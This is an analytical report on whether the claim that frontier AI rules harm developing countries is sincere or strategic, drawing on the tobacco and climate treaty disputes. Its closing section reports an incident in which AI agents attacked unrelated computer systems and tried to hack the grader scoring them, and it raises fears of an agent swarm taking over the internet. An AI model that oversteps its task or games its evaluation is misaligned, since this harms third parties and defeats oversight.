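# When the argument that AI rules harm poor countries is sincere and when it is used to avoid oversight

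## The objection that AI safety rules serve rich countries

Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write binding rules for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike voluntary pledges, binding rules have legal consequences when broken. A common objection, here called the rich-country-agenda objection, is that wealthy countries write these rules for themselves and their companies at the expense of developing countries (low- and middle-income countries, often called the Global South or the Global Majority). Ministers, diplomats, scholars and company lobbyists all raise this objection, for different purposes.

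In 2026, officials from Pakistan and the United States both warned that AI safety measures could shut countries out, but they disagreed about global regulation. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council in September that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. Seven months earlier in New Delhi, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Dar wanted regulation, and *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026)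 reports that he wanted all states to settle it under UN auspices. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright and offered American technology instead.

Whether the objection is true and why a given speaker raises it are separate questions, and the first is easier to answer.

### Voice, harms and cost

People who raise the objection usually mean at least one of three things: that developing countries had no voice in the rules, that the rules don't address the harms most urgent for them, or that the rules make it more expensive to catch up. A person can believe any one of these without the others, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

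The complaint that poorer countries have too little say in AI rules is the best supported. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 through 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 percent came from Latin America and Africa, where about a quarter of the world's people live. The review stops in 2023 and counts voluntary guidelines alongside laws. Since then, the adoption of national AI strategies has gained particular momentum in lower-income countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But a national strategy doesn't bind a company in California, and the complaint has grown louder. At the UN Security Council, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries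 receiving norms they had too little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

The claim that poor countries had no say in AI rules needs some qualification. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, though none of them belongs to the G7, the group of rich democracies that wrote a code of conduct for AI developers the same year. The two binding laws that matter most for frontier AI, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, are domestic legislation. No outside government voted on either one, so Japan had no more of a vote than Kenya. Poor countries are right that they had no say in these laws, but that complaint is at least as much about the lack of a treaty as about rich countries.

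LaForge makes a common distinction in this debate between fear of misuse and fear of "missed use". Governments in countries with advanced AI industries fear misuse, including weapons, propaganda and systems that slip out of human control. Poorer countries are more afraid of "missed use", meaning that they lose out on what AI could do for farming, health and schooling. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, made the point more bluntly at the UN in September 2026, in a line that Jahangir and Hendrix quote: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

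The obvious reply is that frontier AI could hurt poor countries most. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues this by examining how very capable AI would affect vulnerabilities that many of these countries share, including weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology and economies built on exporting the products of cheap labor. For example, companies in rich countries sent IT services and telemarketing abroad because labor there was cheap. If AI can do the work, those companies can bring it home and automate it, and advanced robots may later do the same to manufacturing. The exporting countries would then lose the advantage they had planned to use to grow. The paper also covers more destructive wars, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, cultural subordination and the chance that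 developers lose control of the systems, which would harm every country.

This is a good argument that frontier AI concerns everyone, but a weaker defense of the existing frontier rules, because they leave out the harm that Abungu and colleagues discuss first. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act singles out a similar set of risks, plus harmful manipulation. Neither mentions harms like the closure of a telemarketing firm in Manila whose American client automated the work. So the objection about harms is partly right, and those who make it could just as well ask for wider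 rules as for none.

Others answer that safety pays for itself. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, point to the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which they say cost the country about 2.4% of a year's GDP. States with few resources struggle to absorb such shocks, and AI makes attacks cheaper. (Their figure for Africa can't be right. They put the cost of cybercrime in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but $4.12 billion is well under 1% of the continent's GDP.) In a related conference paper, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the choice between safety and innovation "a false dichotomy". Both work at organizations that promote AI safety, so this conclusion is unsurprising. But they also recommend testing models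 in local languages and measuring AI's effect on the informal economy instead of copying existing safety research, which comes close to admitting that the present agenda has left these things out.

The complaint about cost starts from an undisputed gap between countries in AI capacity. In 2025 American organizations produced 50 notable AI models and Chinese ones 30, according to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford's index. The United States also hosts more than 5,400 data centers, over ten times as many as any other country. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the American share of AI-oriented data center capacity in 2024 at 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts, or 67%. If companies carry out the expansion they have disclosed, the total could reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with three countries holding 81% of it and ten countries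 93%. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data center capacity of all kinds, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Many people there can't yet use AI built elsewhere. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) puts internet use at 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide.

Safety rules did not cause the AI gap between rich and poor countries. It opened when hardly any binding rules existed, because of differences in capital, electricity, chips and skills. Rules could still help keep it open in several ways.

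Compliance costs money, and a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small firm than for Google. LaForge worries that licensing schemes and heavy reporting duties designed for Brussels or Beijing would stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília, whose governments often model their rules on those of the big rule-setters. Rules can also restrict supply. For example, the Biden administration's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. India was in the second tier, as Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi, but so were Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

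If the leading AI companies slow down while everyone else carries on, the gap between them narrows. A limit on frontier development harms those behind it only if they are restricted too, for example by being denied chips or access to models. Dar's warning included this condition, since he described the danger as a few actors setting the pace while restrictions held others back. LaForge goes further and argues that containing AI development would by itself entrench the dominant companies in rich countries. That seems right for a licensing scheme that covers every developer but mostly wrong for a rule that covers only the largest, so the strength of the objection depends largely on whom the existing rules cover.

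### Whom the binding rules cover

Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. Lawmakers chose it because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and it roughly increases with capability.

| | EU AI Act, models "with systemic risk" | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^25 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
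| Company revenue | no threshold | more than $500 million a year, for the fullest duties |
| Main duties | test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

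The European compute line creates a presumption, which a company can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. SB 53 puts lighter duties on any developer above its compute line and requires a safety framework only from those that also pass the revenue line.

Leaving China aside, none of the covered companies appears to be based in a developing country. No company in India, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia or any other such country has announced a training run above either compute line. China is harder to classify. The World Bank's list of July 2025 put it in the upper-middle-income group, and its government calls it a developing country. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pass California's revenue line many times over, and outside estimates place some large Chinese models above Europe's compute line, though the companies rarely disclose enough to settle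 it. If China counts as a developing country, the total is a handful of firms, most of them among the largest technology companies in the world.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models startled investors in early 2025, used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, by a standard approximation. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The approximation multiplies the 37 billion active parameters DeepSeek reported by the 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter needs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects it.

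The same example also supports the best argument on the other side, which is that a European rule aimed at a few giants will gradually come to apply to much smaller firms if the Commission never uses its power to raise the computing threshold. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the computing for that final training run at about $5.6 million. At that price, reaching the European threshold costs about $17 million and reaching the Californian one about $170 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded Indian or Brazilian start-up can afford $17 million, and the price of computing keeps falling. SB 53 has a revenue test that protects smaller firms, but the European Act has no equivalent.

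For now, developers in developing countries usually build AI by adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, to a local language or task. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model takes on the provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A Kenyan company that tunes a model for Swahili will use far less than that.

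The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, have no compute threshold. They apply to a small firm in Bangalore that sells such software in Europe just as they do to one in Munich. Someone who complains that European AI law burdens developing countries may well have these duties in mind, and may well be right. Speakers often conflate them with the rules that do have a compute threshold, sometimes out of confusion and sometimes because a complaint about one kind of rule helps them attack the other.

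### Sincere, strategic and mixed

The second possibility is that speakers use the argument strategically, meaning that they make it mainly for the result it brings them, whether or not they believe it and whether or not it is true. Most of the literature on this use of arguments is older than the dispute over AI.

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig coined the term "rhetorical action" for the strategic use of arguments based on norms. His 2001 article *The Community Trap* applies it to the European Union's decision to admit the countries of central and eastern Europe. Several member governments expected to lose subsidies and influence, and would have preferred looser ties. Governments that expected to gain, including Germany and Britain, kept reminding them that the Union had always professed to be open to every European democracy. The reluctant members couldn't reject this without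 disowning their own past statements, so they gave way. The argument worked because the listeners had publicly committed themselves to the norm, and the speakers' sincerity hardly mattered. The objection that AI safety rules serve rich countries is useful partly for the same reason, since nearly every government that wants such rules has also signed declarations about closing the digital divide.

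*The Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995), by the social theorist Jon Elster, draws on the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions of the late eighteenth century. Delegates with interests at stake presented them as principles, since an appeal to the common good wins over neutrals and an openly selfish demand does not. Elster saw that this constrains the speaker. A principle that matches the speaker's interest too perfectly arouses suspicion, so the speaker has to choose one that departs from that interest a little. Having invoked the principle, the speaker can't easily drop it when it becomes inconvenient. These constraints suggest that an outsider can look at what the speaker has given up by making the argument, and at whether the speaker stands by it when circumstances change.

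The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations last. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public case for the laws and the bootleggers quietly gave practical support, without the two groups needing to coordinate. An AI company that calls for rules its smaller rivals can't afford would fit this pattern. In the dispute over developing countries, such pairings more often work against regulation. A minister from a poor country makes the moral case out of a real grievance, and a company or exporting government that would do well without rules supports it out of self-interest.

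The term "bootlegger" is easy to misuse, because knowing who profits from a law does not settle whether the law is a good idea. A lobbyist for a large AI company who points out that few African states helped to write the world's AI rules is correct, even if the lobbyist's only aim is to stop those rules. A trade official in Accra who worries about what California's SB 53 will do to Ghanaian start-ups is sincere but mistaken, because no Ghanaian start-up comes close to the law's thresholds. A speaker's motives, good or bad, are therefore a poor reason to accept or reject the objection.

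Motive still matters in practice because it helps predict how the speaker will respond to an offer of what the objection asks for. A government that wants a say in making the rules will probably accept one, while a government that wants no rules will raise another objection.

Few cases are purely sincere or purely strategic. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes India's conduct at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, where its prime minister argued that developing countries deserved room to grow within the remaining carbon budget and that rich countries should cut emissions first. The argument was fair, given that rich countries had emitted most of the carbon. India was probably sincere, but it was also the world's third-largest emitter and was protecting its plans to keep burning coal. The final agreement asked rich countries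 to take the lead with absolute cuts, which the paper credits largely to India's insistence. The paper also borrows a definition of policy narratives as "strategic constructions of a policy reality". That definition fits this episode, but it is too broad to distinguish one speaker from another because it makes every policy story strategic.

Motives are mixed partly because the people within a government or company want different things. A foreign ministry may care about having a voice at the UN while the technology ministry is courting data center investment, and one speech has to serve both. Inside a company, an engineer who believes that open models will help African farmers and a lawyer who wants to avoid liability can sign the same letter. Individuals also tend to adopt beliefs that benefit them. Speakers sometimes state their interest openly, and a speaker who hopes to sell something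 can still believe that the buyer needs it. The speech in which Kratsios worried about the isolation of developing countries went on to announce American financing to help them import American AI.

The definition of strategic use contains the word "mainly" because nearly everyone who raises the objection gains something by it. It is harder to establish whether a speaker would keep raising it without that gain, and this requires either private papers or a long public record.

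## How motives were checked in the tobacco and climate treaty disputes

In the late 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced the big cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal papers, so outsiders can compare what the industry told poor countries with what its executives told one another. No comparable set of internal papers exists for Saudi Arabia, which has opposed strong climate treaties from inside the developing countries' negotiating bloc. But its delegates have left a public record of more than thirty years.

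### The tobacco growers' association

In 1999 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked a committee of outside experts to search tobacco companies' papers for attempts to interfere with WHO's work against smoking. The committee's report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), traces the companies' interest in poor countries to a meeting in Bonn in December 1978. Manufacturers were preparing for a conference on smoking in Stockholm the following June, where they expected WHO to accuse them of selling high-tar cigarettes in poor countries and taking land and labor away from food crops. In an analysis of the conference for the industry, E. Brueckner warned that once poor countries had taken a stand against tobacco, rational argument would hardly win them back. Brueckner proposed to "stop the development towards a Third World commitment against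 tobacco" and to bring as many of those countries as possible over to the industry's side.

The tobacco companies first feared being accused of exploiting the poor, then turned that accusation on their critics. Their lobbyists told ministers and UN delegates that smoking-related illness was a rich country's concern, that rich countries were imposing their priorities on poor ones, and that farmers would suffer as a result. In 1984 George Dalley of Philip Morris wrote that an appeal to development, combined with nationalism, could "lead third world governments to resist the efforts of the do-gooders from WHO".

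Cigarette companies needed someone more trusted to make the argument. The International Tobacco Growers' Association (ITGA) says that growers' organizations from six exporting countries, including Malawi and Zimbabwe, founded it in 1984. In October 1988 John Bloxcidge of INFOTAB, the manufacturers' joint lobbying office, proposed building it up. He wrote that the manufacturers would control its main funding, and that it could "'front' for our third world lobby activities at WHO" and win over governments that distrusted multinational companies. *ITGA al descubierto* (Must 2001), a guide for the health charity PATH Canada, reports that Bob Ely, an executive at British American Tobacco (BAT), put his company's share of the cost at about a quarter, or $50,000, which implies a total of roughly $200,000. The association later claimed to represent 33 million people.

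Tobacco Tactics' *International Tobacco Growers Association*, a page kept by researchers at the University of Bath, describes the association as a front that the manufacturers set up. The 1988 memo fits a takeover better, because in it Bloxcidge described an existing growers' body that was badly run and short of money but could become what the industry wanted. A takeover makes it more plausible that some members meant what they said.

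The companies closely controlled the association's message. In 1992 Martin Oldman, a former INFOTAB official, said the main job of his new consultancy was to "control the international voice of agro-tobacco on behalf of its clients", the large cigarette companies. A year earlier he had written that paying for the association had given the industry a chance to "capture the moral high ground". Hallmark, a public relations firm in Winchester, England, later took over the work. According to Must, its staff wrote the text of the magazine *Africa Tobacco* and emailed it to Zimbabwe for layout and printing. In 2000 the association admitted on its website that manufacturers funded it directly and indirectly, but in its submission that August to WHO's public hearing on the proposed tobacco treaty, it mentioned only members' fees, advertising and consultancy services.

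The campaign's effect is less clear. In 1986 the industry lobbied in 38 countries before a vote on smoking at the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. More than 20 delegations voiced reservations, but the resolution passed unanimously. Two years later Heatherwick Ntaba, Malawi's chief of health services, told the Assembly that WHO was condemning poor communities to deprivation to fight diseases of the affluent North. According to WHO's experts, his family held tobacco interests. In 1992 Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe and others won a resolution asking the UN to study what tobacco control would do to producing economies. The industry celebrated because the study brought in agencies more concerned with farming and trade than with health. But the UN office meant to coordinate the work closed in 1999, having achieved little. Neil Collishaw, who had run WHO's tobacco program at the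 time, called it "basically neither helpful nor hurtful".

The papers record what lobbyists believed they had achieved, or what they wanted their employers to believe. A 1992 BAT report called the company's part in the resolution important but unquantifiable, and the experts conceded that without extensive interviews they couldn't tell how far the companies were responsible for any delegate's vote or speech. They also judged that most of the lobbying had been open. The experts described a 1988 meeting in Boca Raton, Florida, at which Philip Morris executives planned to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" WHO's tobacco work. Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* reports that the company confirmed the meeting but denied that purpose, though its own written plan makes the denial hard to believe. The archive is very little help in judging the Malawian government's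 motives, since a minister in Lilongwe could have reached the same position without a cigarette company's help.

### Which fears were real in Malawi

Malawi is one of the world's poorest countries and the world's largest producer of burley, a type of tobacco leaf, according to *Tobacco growing and the sustainable development goals, Malawi*. Only 5% of the crop is smoked in Malawi. Tobacco has historically brought in about 70% of the country's export revenue, according to Health Policy Watch's *Malawi Finally Ratifies Tobacco Control Convention*. If the world smokes less, Malawi loses much of its export income, while most of the people whose health improves live elsewhere.

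The tobacco companies' warnings of economic harm were mostly false for producing countries in general but mostly true for Malawi, their main example. *Tobacco companies' use of developing countries' economic reliance on tobacco* (Otañez, Mamudu and Glantz, 2009) describes how the industry produced and circulated reports predicting lost jobs and foreign earnings there. The World Bank concluded in 1999 that such fears were largely unfounded and that most national economies would gain from tobacco control, according to *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a 2012 study of company papers. But the Bank made an exception for a few farming economies that depend heavily on the crop, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. WHO's own experts recommended that the organization deal with the "legitimate economic issues" that the loss of the crop would raise.

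The argument about health priorities was also partly true. In 2000 Philip Morris paid for Malawian representatives of the growers' association to attend a UN meeting on the treaty, according to *'Public enemy no. 1'*, a study of the industry's funding of AIDS work. The representatives told the company that they had advised their government's delegation, and the government said in its statement that Malawi's tobacco deaths were exaggerated and that malaria and AIDS were more important. Roughly one adult in seven in Malawi had HIV at the time, so a health minister with no interest in tobacco might well have agreed about the priorities. But in an internal message that Tobacco Tactics reproduces, the BAT manager Shabanji Opukah backed a plan for growers to use an African AIDS conference to "challenge and ridicule the WHO convention", which he called a way of getting value from the company's subscription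 to the association.

Malawi's union of tobacco tenants, who grow the leaf on other people's estates, did not share the association's view and wrote to the president in support of reducing the country's reliance on the crop. That letter appears in *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation*. The paper also reports the reasons people in Malawi gave for their government staying out of the treaty. They mentioned opposition from farmers and companies, the low number of smokers, and a belief that ratifying would bind Malawi to Articles 17 and 18, which deal with tobacco growing. Officials expected those articles to cut production, but neither bans or caps the crop. Article 17 calls for governments to promote economically viable alternatives for growers, and Article 18 calls for them to protect the environment and growers' health.

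Staying out of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control gave Malawi's farmers little protection. Nearly all their tobacco is exported, so the laws that matter are those of the countries that buy it, and those countries joined the treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. It now has 183 parties with more than 90% of the world's population, according to WHO.

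Malawi was the last of the tobacco treaty's 183 parties to join, in August 2023, when tobacco still brought in over half of its export revenue and many farmers remained loyal to the crop. Its government has since assessed what it needs to carry out the treaty and set up a coordination unit and a task force, according to Malawi Broadcasting Corporation's *Malawi commended for progress on tobacco control*. Zimbabwe gave up its long opposition in 2014. Lown, McDaniel and Malone (2016) searched 542 documents for the reasons in *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*. Their title suggests that Zimbabwe joined without greatly changing its view of the crop.

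The growers' association has continued to object to the treaty. At the treaty's 2010 conference in Uruguay, it organized protests by farmers, including protests against the articles on alternatives to tobacco. It applied for observer status before the 2024 conference in Panama, did not get it, and complained, accurately, that the treaty shut farmers out. Governments exclude the association because the treaty requires them to protect their policies from the industry's interests, and they regard the association as part of the industry, largely because of its past. Any independent growers who now belong to it are also excluded because of what the companies did in their name.

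### Saudi Arabia and the small islands

Most developing countries negotiate on climate through the G77, a bloc of more than 130 members that works alongside China. Saudi Arabia, a founding member, still negotiates as a developing country, although the World Bank classes it as high-income and its income per person is roughly fifty times Malawi's. The bloc decides by consensus, so one member can hold up all the others. The wider climate conference also decides by consensus because its members have never agreed on a voting rule, largely owing to resistance from Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters.

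The Saudi government has been open about its interest in protecting oil exports. During the 2009 Copenhagen summit, WAMC's *Saudi Arabia Tries To Stall Global Emissions Limits* (2009) reported that Saudi officials feared emissions cuts would reduce those exports and asked for compensation. The 1992 climate convention's list of countries that need special consideration begins with small islands and also includes countries that depend on fossil fuel exports. Saudi delegates have used this list to argue that help for countries threatened by climate change must move in step with help for countries threatened by climate *policy*. Negotiators call the second subject "response measures". As a result, talks on aid for drought or flood defenses could stall over oil revenue. Boethius, in *The Gulf's stance in the global climate talks*, an opinion piece written before the 2011 Durban summit, recalls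 Saudi delegates claiming compensation and arguing that no climate agreement would be necessary for another 18 months.

Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who had worked for the UN's climate secretariat, asked whether Saudi Arabia was obstructing the climate talks or just bargaining hard. In *Striving for No* (2008), she points out that scholars of international relations often assume governments negotiate because they want an agreement, and she uses Saudi Arabia as an example of a delegation that doesn't. The criterion is therefore what a country wants from the talks. A hard bargainer holds out for better terms but would accept some agreement that the others could live with. An obstructor would rather have no agreement, or one too weak to matter, and takes part to prevent anything stronger.

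A country is bargaining hard if it would prefer at least one effective and attainable agreement to no agreement, and obstructing if it would not. Nobody outside the delegation can observe that preference, and both kinds of country delay, make large demands and threaten to walk out. The difference shows up in their conduct over time. Hard bargainers trade, and they propose wording that others might accept. They also have little reason to fight over matters that don't affect their interests, such as procedure or scientific findings, unless the fight itself is useful.

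On these signs Saudi Arabia looks much more like an obstructor. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), from the Climate Social Science Network (CSSN), a group of academics who study opposition to climate policy, updates Depledge's account. It describes Saudi envoys as among the most active in every track of the talks, and treats their disputes with new climate science, in the negotiations and in the UN's scientific panel, as a core part of the strategy. It finds little sign of change even though Saudi Arabia has become hotter and its groundwater has fallen. Other governments conceded part of what Saudi delegates asked for by creating a standing forum on response measures in 2011 and a committee of experts on the subject in 2018. Saudi resistance to limits on fossil fuels continued after both.

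Some evidence weighs against the charge that Saudi Arabia obstructs climate agreements. It ratified the Paris Agreement in 2016, and in 2023 it did not block a conference text that called for a transition away from fossil fuels. But each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, so joining required little of it, and the 2023 text is not legally binding. Most of those who call the Saudis obstructive also want strong climate treaties, so the events they record are more reliable evidence than their judgments. Without internal papers, no one can say what a particular delay was meant to achieve.

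The small island states are a useful comparison with Saudi Arabia because they belong to the same bloc, use the same language of injustice and also demand compensation. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed that industrialized countries pay into an insurance pool for islands threatened by the rising sea. In 1994 the islands' alliance proposed the first draft of a binding protocol, under which industrialized countries would cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. Rich countries refused to create a fund for climate losses until 2022. In the meantime the islands joined the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement and kept asking for both the money and the cuts, whereas Saudi delegates made progress on cuts conditional on compensation.

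Other developing countries saw that the oil exporters' interests differed from theirs. At the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, India and many others drafted a common position without the oil exporters, which helped open the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol. In 2009 campaigners in 18 countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Nepal, protested at Saudi embassies and UN offices. Inside Climate News' *Groups in 18 Poor Nations Protest Saudi Arabia's Obstructionism at Climate Talks* reports their accusation that Saudi delegates had tried to remove language supporting vulnerable countries. It also reports that the Saudis had blocked consensus within the G77 at talks in Bonn that March. At Copenhagen, a few weeks after the protests, the Pacific island state of Tuvalu asked for a binding protocol that would eventually cover the larger developing economies too. Saudi Arabia,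 China and India opposed it.

One vote against a treaty proves little about a country's motives. India blocked Tuvalu's proposal in 2009 but accepted the Paris Agreement in 2015, once it had won the wording it wanted on rich countries' emissions cuts. By Depledge's criterion, this was hard bargaining.

### Seven tests of strategic use

The two disputes suggest seven tests of whether a speaker is using an objection strategically. No scholar has published them as a set. The list is this report's own, and it rests on only two disputes, both unusually well documented.

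| Test | Question | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Does the speaker propose a change that would make the rule acceptable, or only that there be no rule? | Draft amendments, written submissions |
| Concession | When the speaker is offered what the objection asks for, does the objection end? | Successive drafts, statements before and after a compromise |
| Consistency | Does the speaker say and do the same in other forums, at home and over time? | Domestic laws, speeches to other audiences, old statements |
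| Cost | Has the speaker given up money, votes or advantage for the stated cause? | Budgets, voting records, contracts lost or refused |
| Funding | Who paid for, drafted or organized the argument? | Lobbying registers, annual reports, court papers, staff's former employers |
| Consent | Do the people or countries spoken for agree with what is said in their name? | Votes, surveys, unions, rival associations |
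| Burden | Would the rule in fact fall on the countries or people said to be harmed? | The legal text, trade figures, independent forecasts |

The result of a check is evidence of strategic use only to the extent that sincere speakers would produce it less often than strategic ones. If, for illustration, four in five strategic speakers and one in five sincere speakers raised a new objection after winning their point, seeing this happen would multiply the odds of strategic use by four. If six in ten strategic speakers and three in ten sincere ones took money from an interested company, finding the money would only double the odds. Nobody has measured such rates. Multiplying the effects of several findings would also overstate the evidence when one finding explains another, as when an organization ignores the people it claims to represent because a company pays it to.

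Saudi Arabia formally passes the remedy test because it asked for compensation, a specific change that would in principle have made climate treaties acceptable to it. But a speaker can choose a remedy because no one will grant it, and few parliaments would vote to compensate one of the world's largest oil exporters for lost sales. The test can also be unfair to poor countries. A delegation of two may have a real grievance but no lawyer to turn it into an amendment, while a large company can submit a hundred pages of proposed wording that would take years to discuss. Sometimes a rule is simply bad, and a sincere critic may ask for its removal rather than an amendment.

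The concession test is the most informative of the seven because strategic speakers can pass it only by dropping their objection. It works only if the concession is real. Saudi Arabia received a forum and a committee but no compensation, so it could fairly say that its demand had not been met. Similarly, the tobacco treaty promises to promote alternatives to tobacco but has no dedicated fund to pay for them, so a farmer who kept objecting might have done so because the funding was missing. But the growers' association protested against the articles on alternatives themselves, which counts against it, because a body that wanted growers to have a choice would have demanded the money.

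A check for consistency exposed the association in 2000, when it gave WHO and visitors to its website different accounts of its funding. But inconsistency often has an innocent cause. People change their minds, and parts of a government can disagree. In 1986 Zimbabwe's growers lobbied their health minister against a WHO resolution, found that he disagreed, and went to the agriculture minister, who backed them. A foreign diplomat could have heard opposite views in Harare in the same week without anyone being insincere. Malawi's government is similarly divided between officials who deal with disease and those who deal with the crop. A well-run campaign can also be extremely consistent, as Saudi climate diplomacy has been since the 1990s, so passing this check may show only that a speaker is disciplined.

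Judging motives by what a speaker gives up can mislead, because spending money on a cause looks like a sacrifice even when the spender expects a return. The $50,000 that BAT expected to pay toward the growers' association in 1988 was meant to buy a lobby against WHO's work on smoking, which threatened its sales. Opukah later described the company's payments as a subscription from which it should get value. The small islands also gave up less than one might expect, since their own emissions are tiny and the binding cuts they asked for would have fallen almost entirely on others. But Tuvalu did risk something at Copenhagen by breaking publicly with China and India, much larger states whose goodwill matters to a small one. This test hardly applies to the poorest speakers, because they have little to give up.

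In the tobacco case, tracing the funding was the main way to identify motives, but the evidence came too late to help anyone at the time. An observer in Geneva in 1992 would have seen several African governments ask for a study of how a health policy might affect poor farmers. The request was reasonable and the problem was real, and the observer could not have read Oldman's letters. Lobbying registers and financial disclosure now make some of this evidence easier to find, though mostly in rich countries. The funding test is almost useless for a government like Saudi Arabia's, which pays its own delegates. It can also discredit honest groups, because organizations in poor countries often depend on foreign donors. Some of the association's accusers also depend on donors with a cause. Bath's Tobacco Tactics researchers, for example, have received money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns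 against smoking. Their evidence is credible because they quote papers that anyone can check, and claims funded by a company should be judged on their evidence too.

Checking consent requires deciding who speaks for whom. The growers' association had members, and the Malawian farmers who told Health Policy Watch they were attached to tobacco were presumably sincere, but the tenants' union wanted the country to depend on the crop less. Landowners, tenants and laborers have different interests, and landowners usually have the better-organized association. Governments' positions are easier to establish. African states negotiated largely as a bloc in favor of a strong tobacco treaty, which undercuts the claim that rich countries imposed it on them. In the climate dispute, the protests in 18 countries and the draft that India and others wrote without the oil exporters both suggest that Saudi Arabia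 did not speak for poorer countries. The draft is the better evidence, since campaigners can organize a protest on behalf of people who never asked for one.

Unlike the other tests, the burden test checks whether the objection is true, so it gives only indirect evidence of motive. If a rule couldn't possibly hurt the people named in the objection, the speaker may have other reasons for objecting. But a real burden doesn't prove sincerity, as BAT's use of Malawi's farmers shows. Outsiders have to rely on forecasts, which interested parties often commission. In the 1980s, for example, the tobacco industry paid for economic studies of tobacco. Outsiders also have to identify the cause of the burden correctly. Malawi's farmers faced losses from falling demand abroad whether or not their government signed the treaty. A speaker who is wrong about the burden may only have misread the treaty, as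 Malawian officials seem to have done with its articles on tobacco growing.

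## Developing countries' replies to the 2026 call to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace of frontier AI development, 22 leaders called for international control, and governments of developing countries replied at the UN within days. The dispute is three months old, and outsiders have no private letters like those from the tobacco growers' association's sponsors, or thirty years of speeches like Saudi Arabia's, by which to judge these governments' motives. For now, the evidence is what the governments asked for, what they signed and how they have voted on a similar question.

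### The companies' call

On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026).

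Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The public was already alarmed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an Anthropic employee's public resignation that week and a surge of outrage in Congress.

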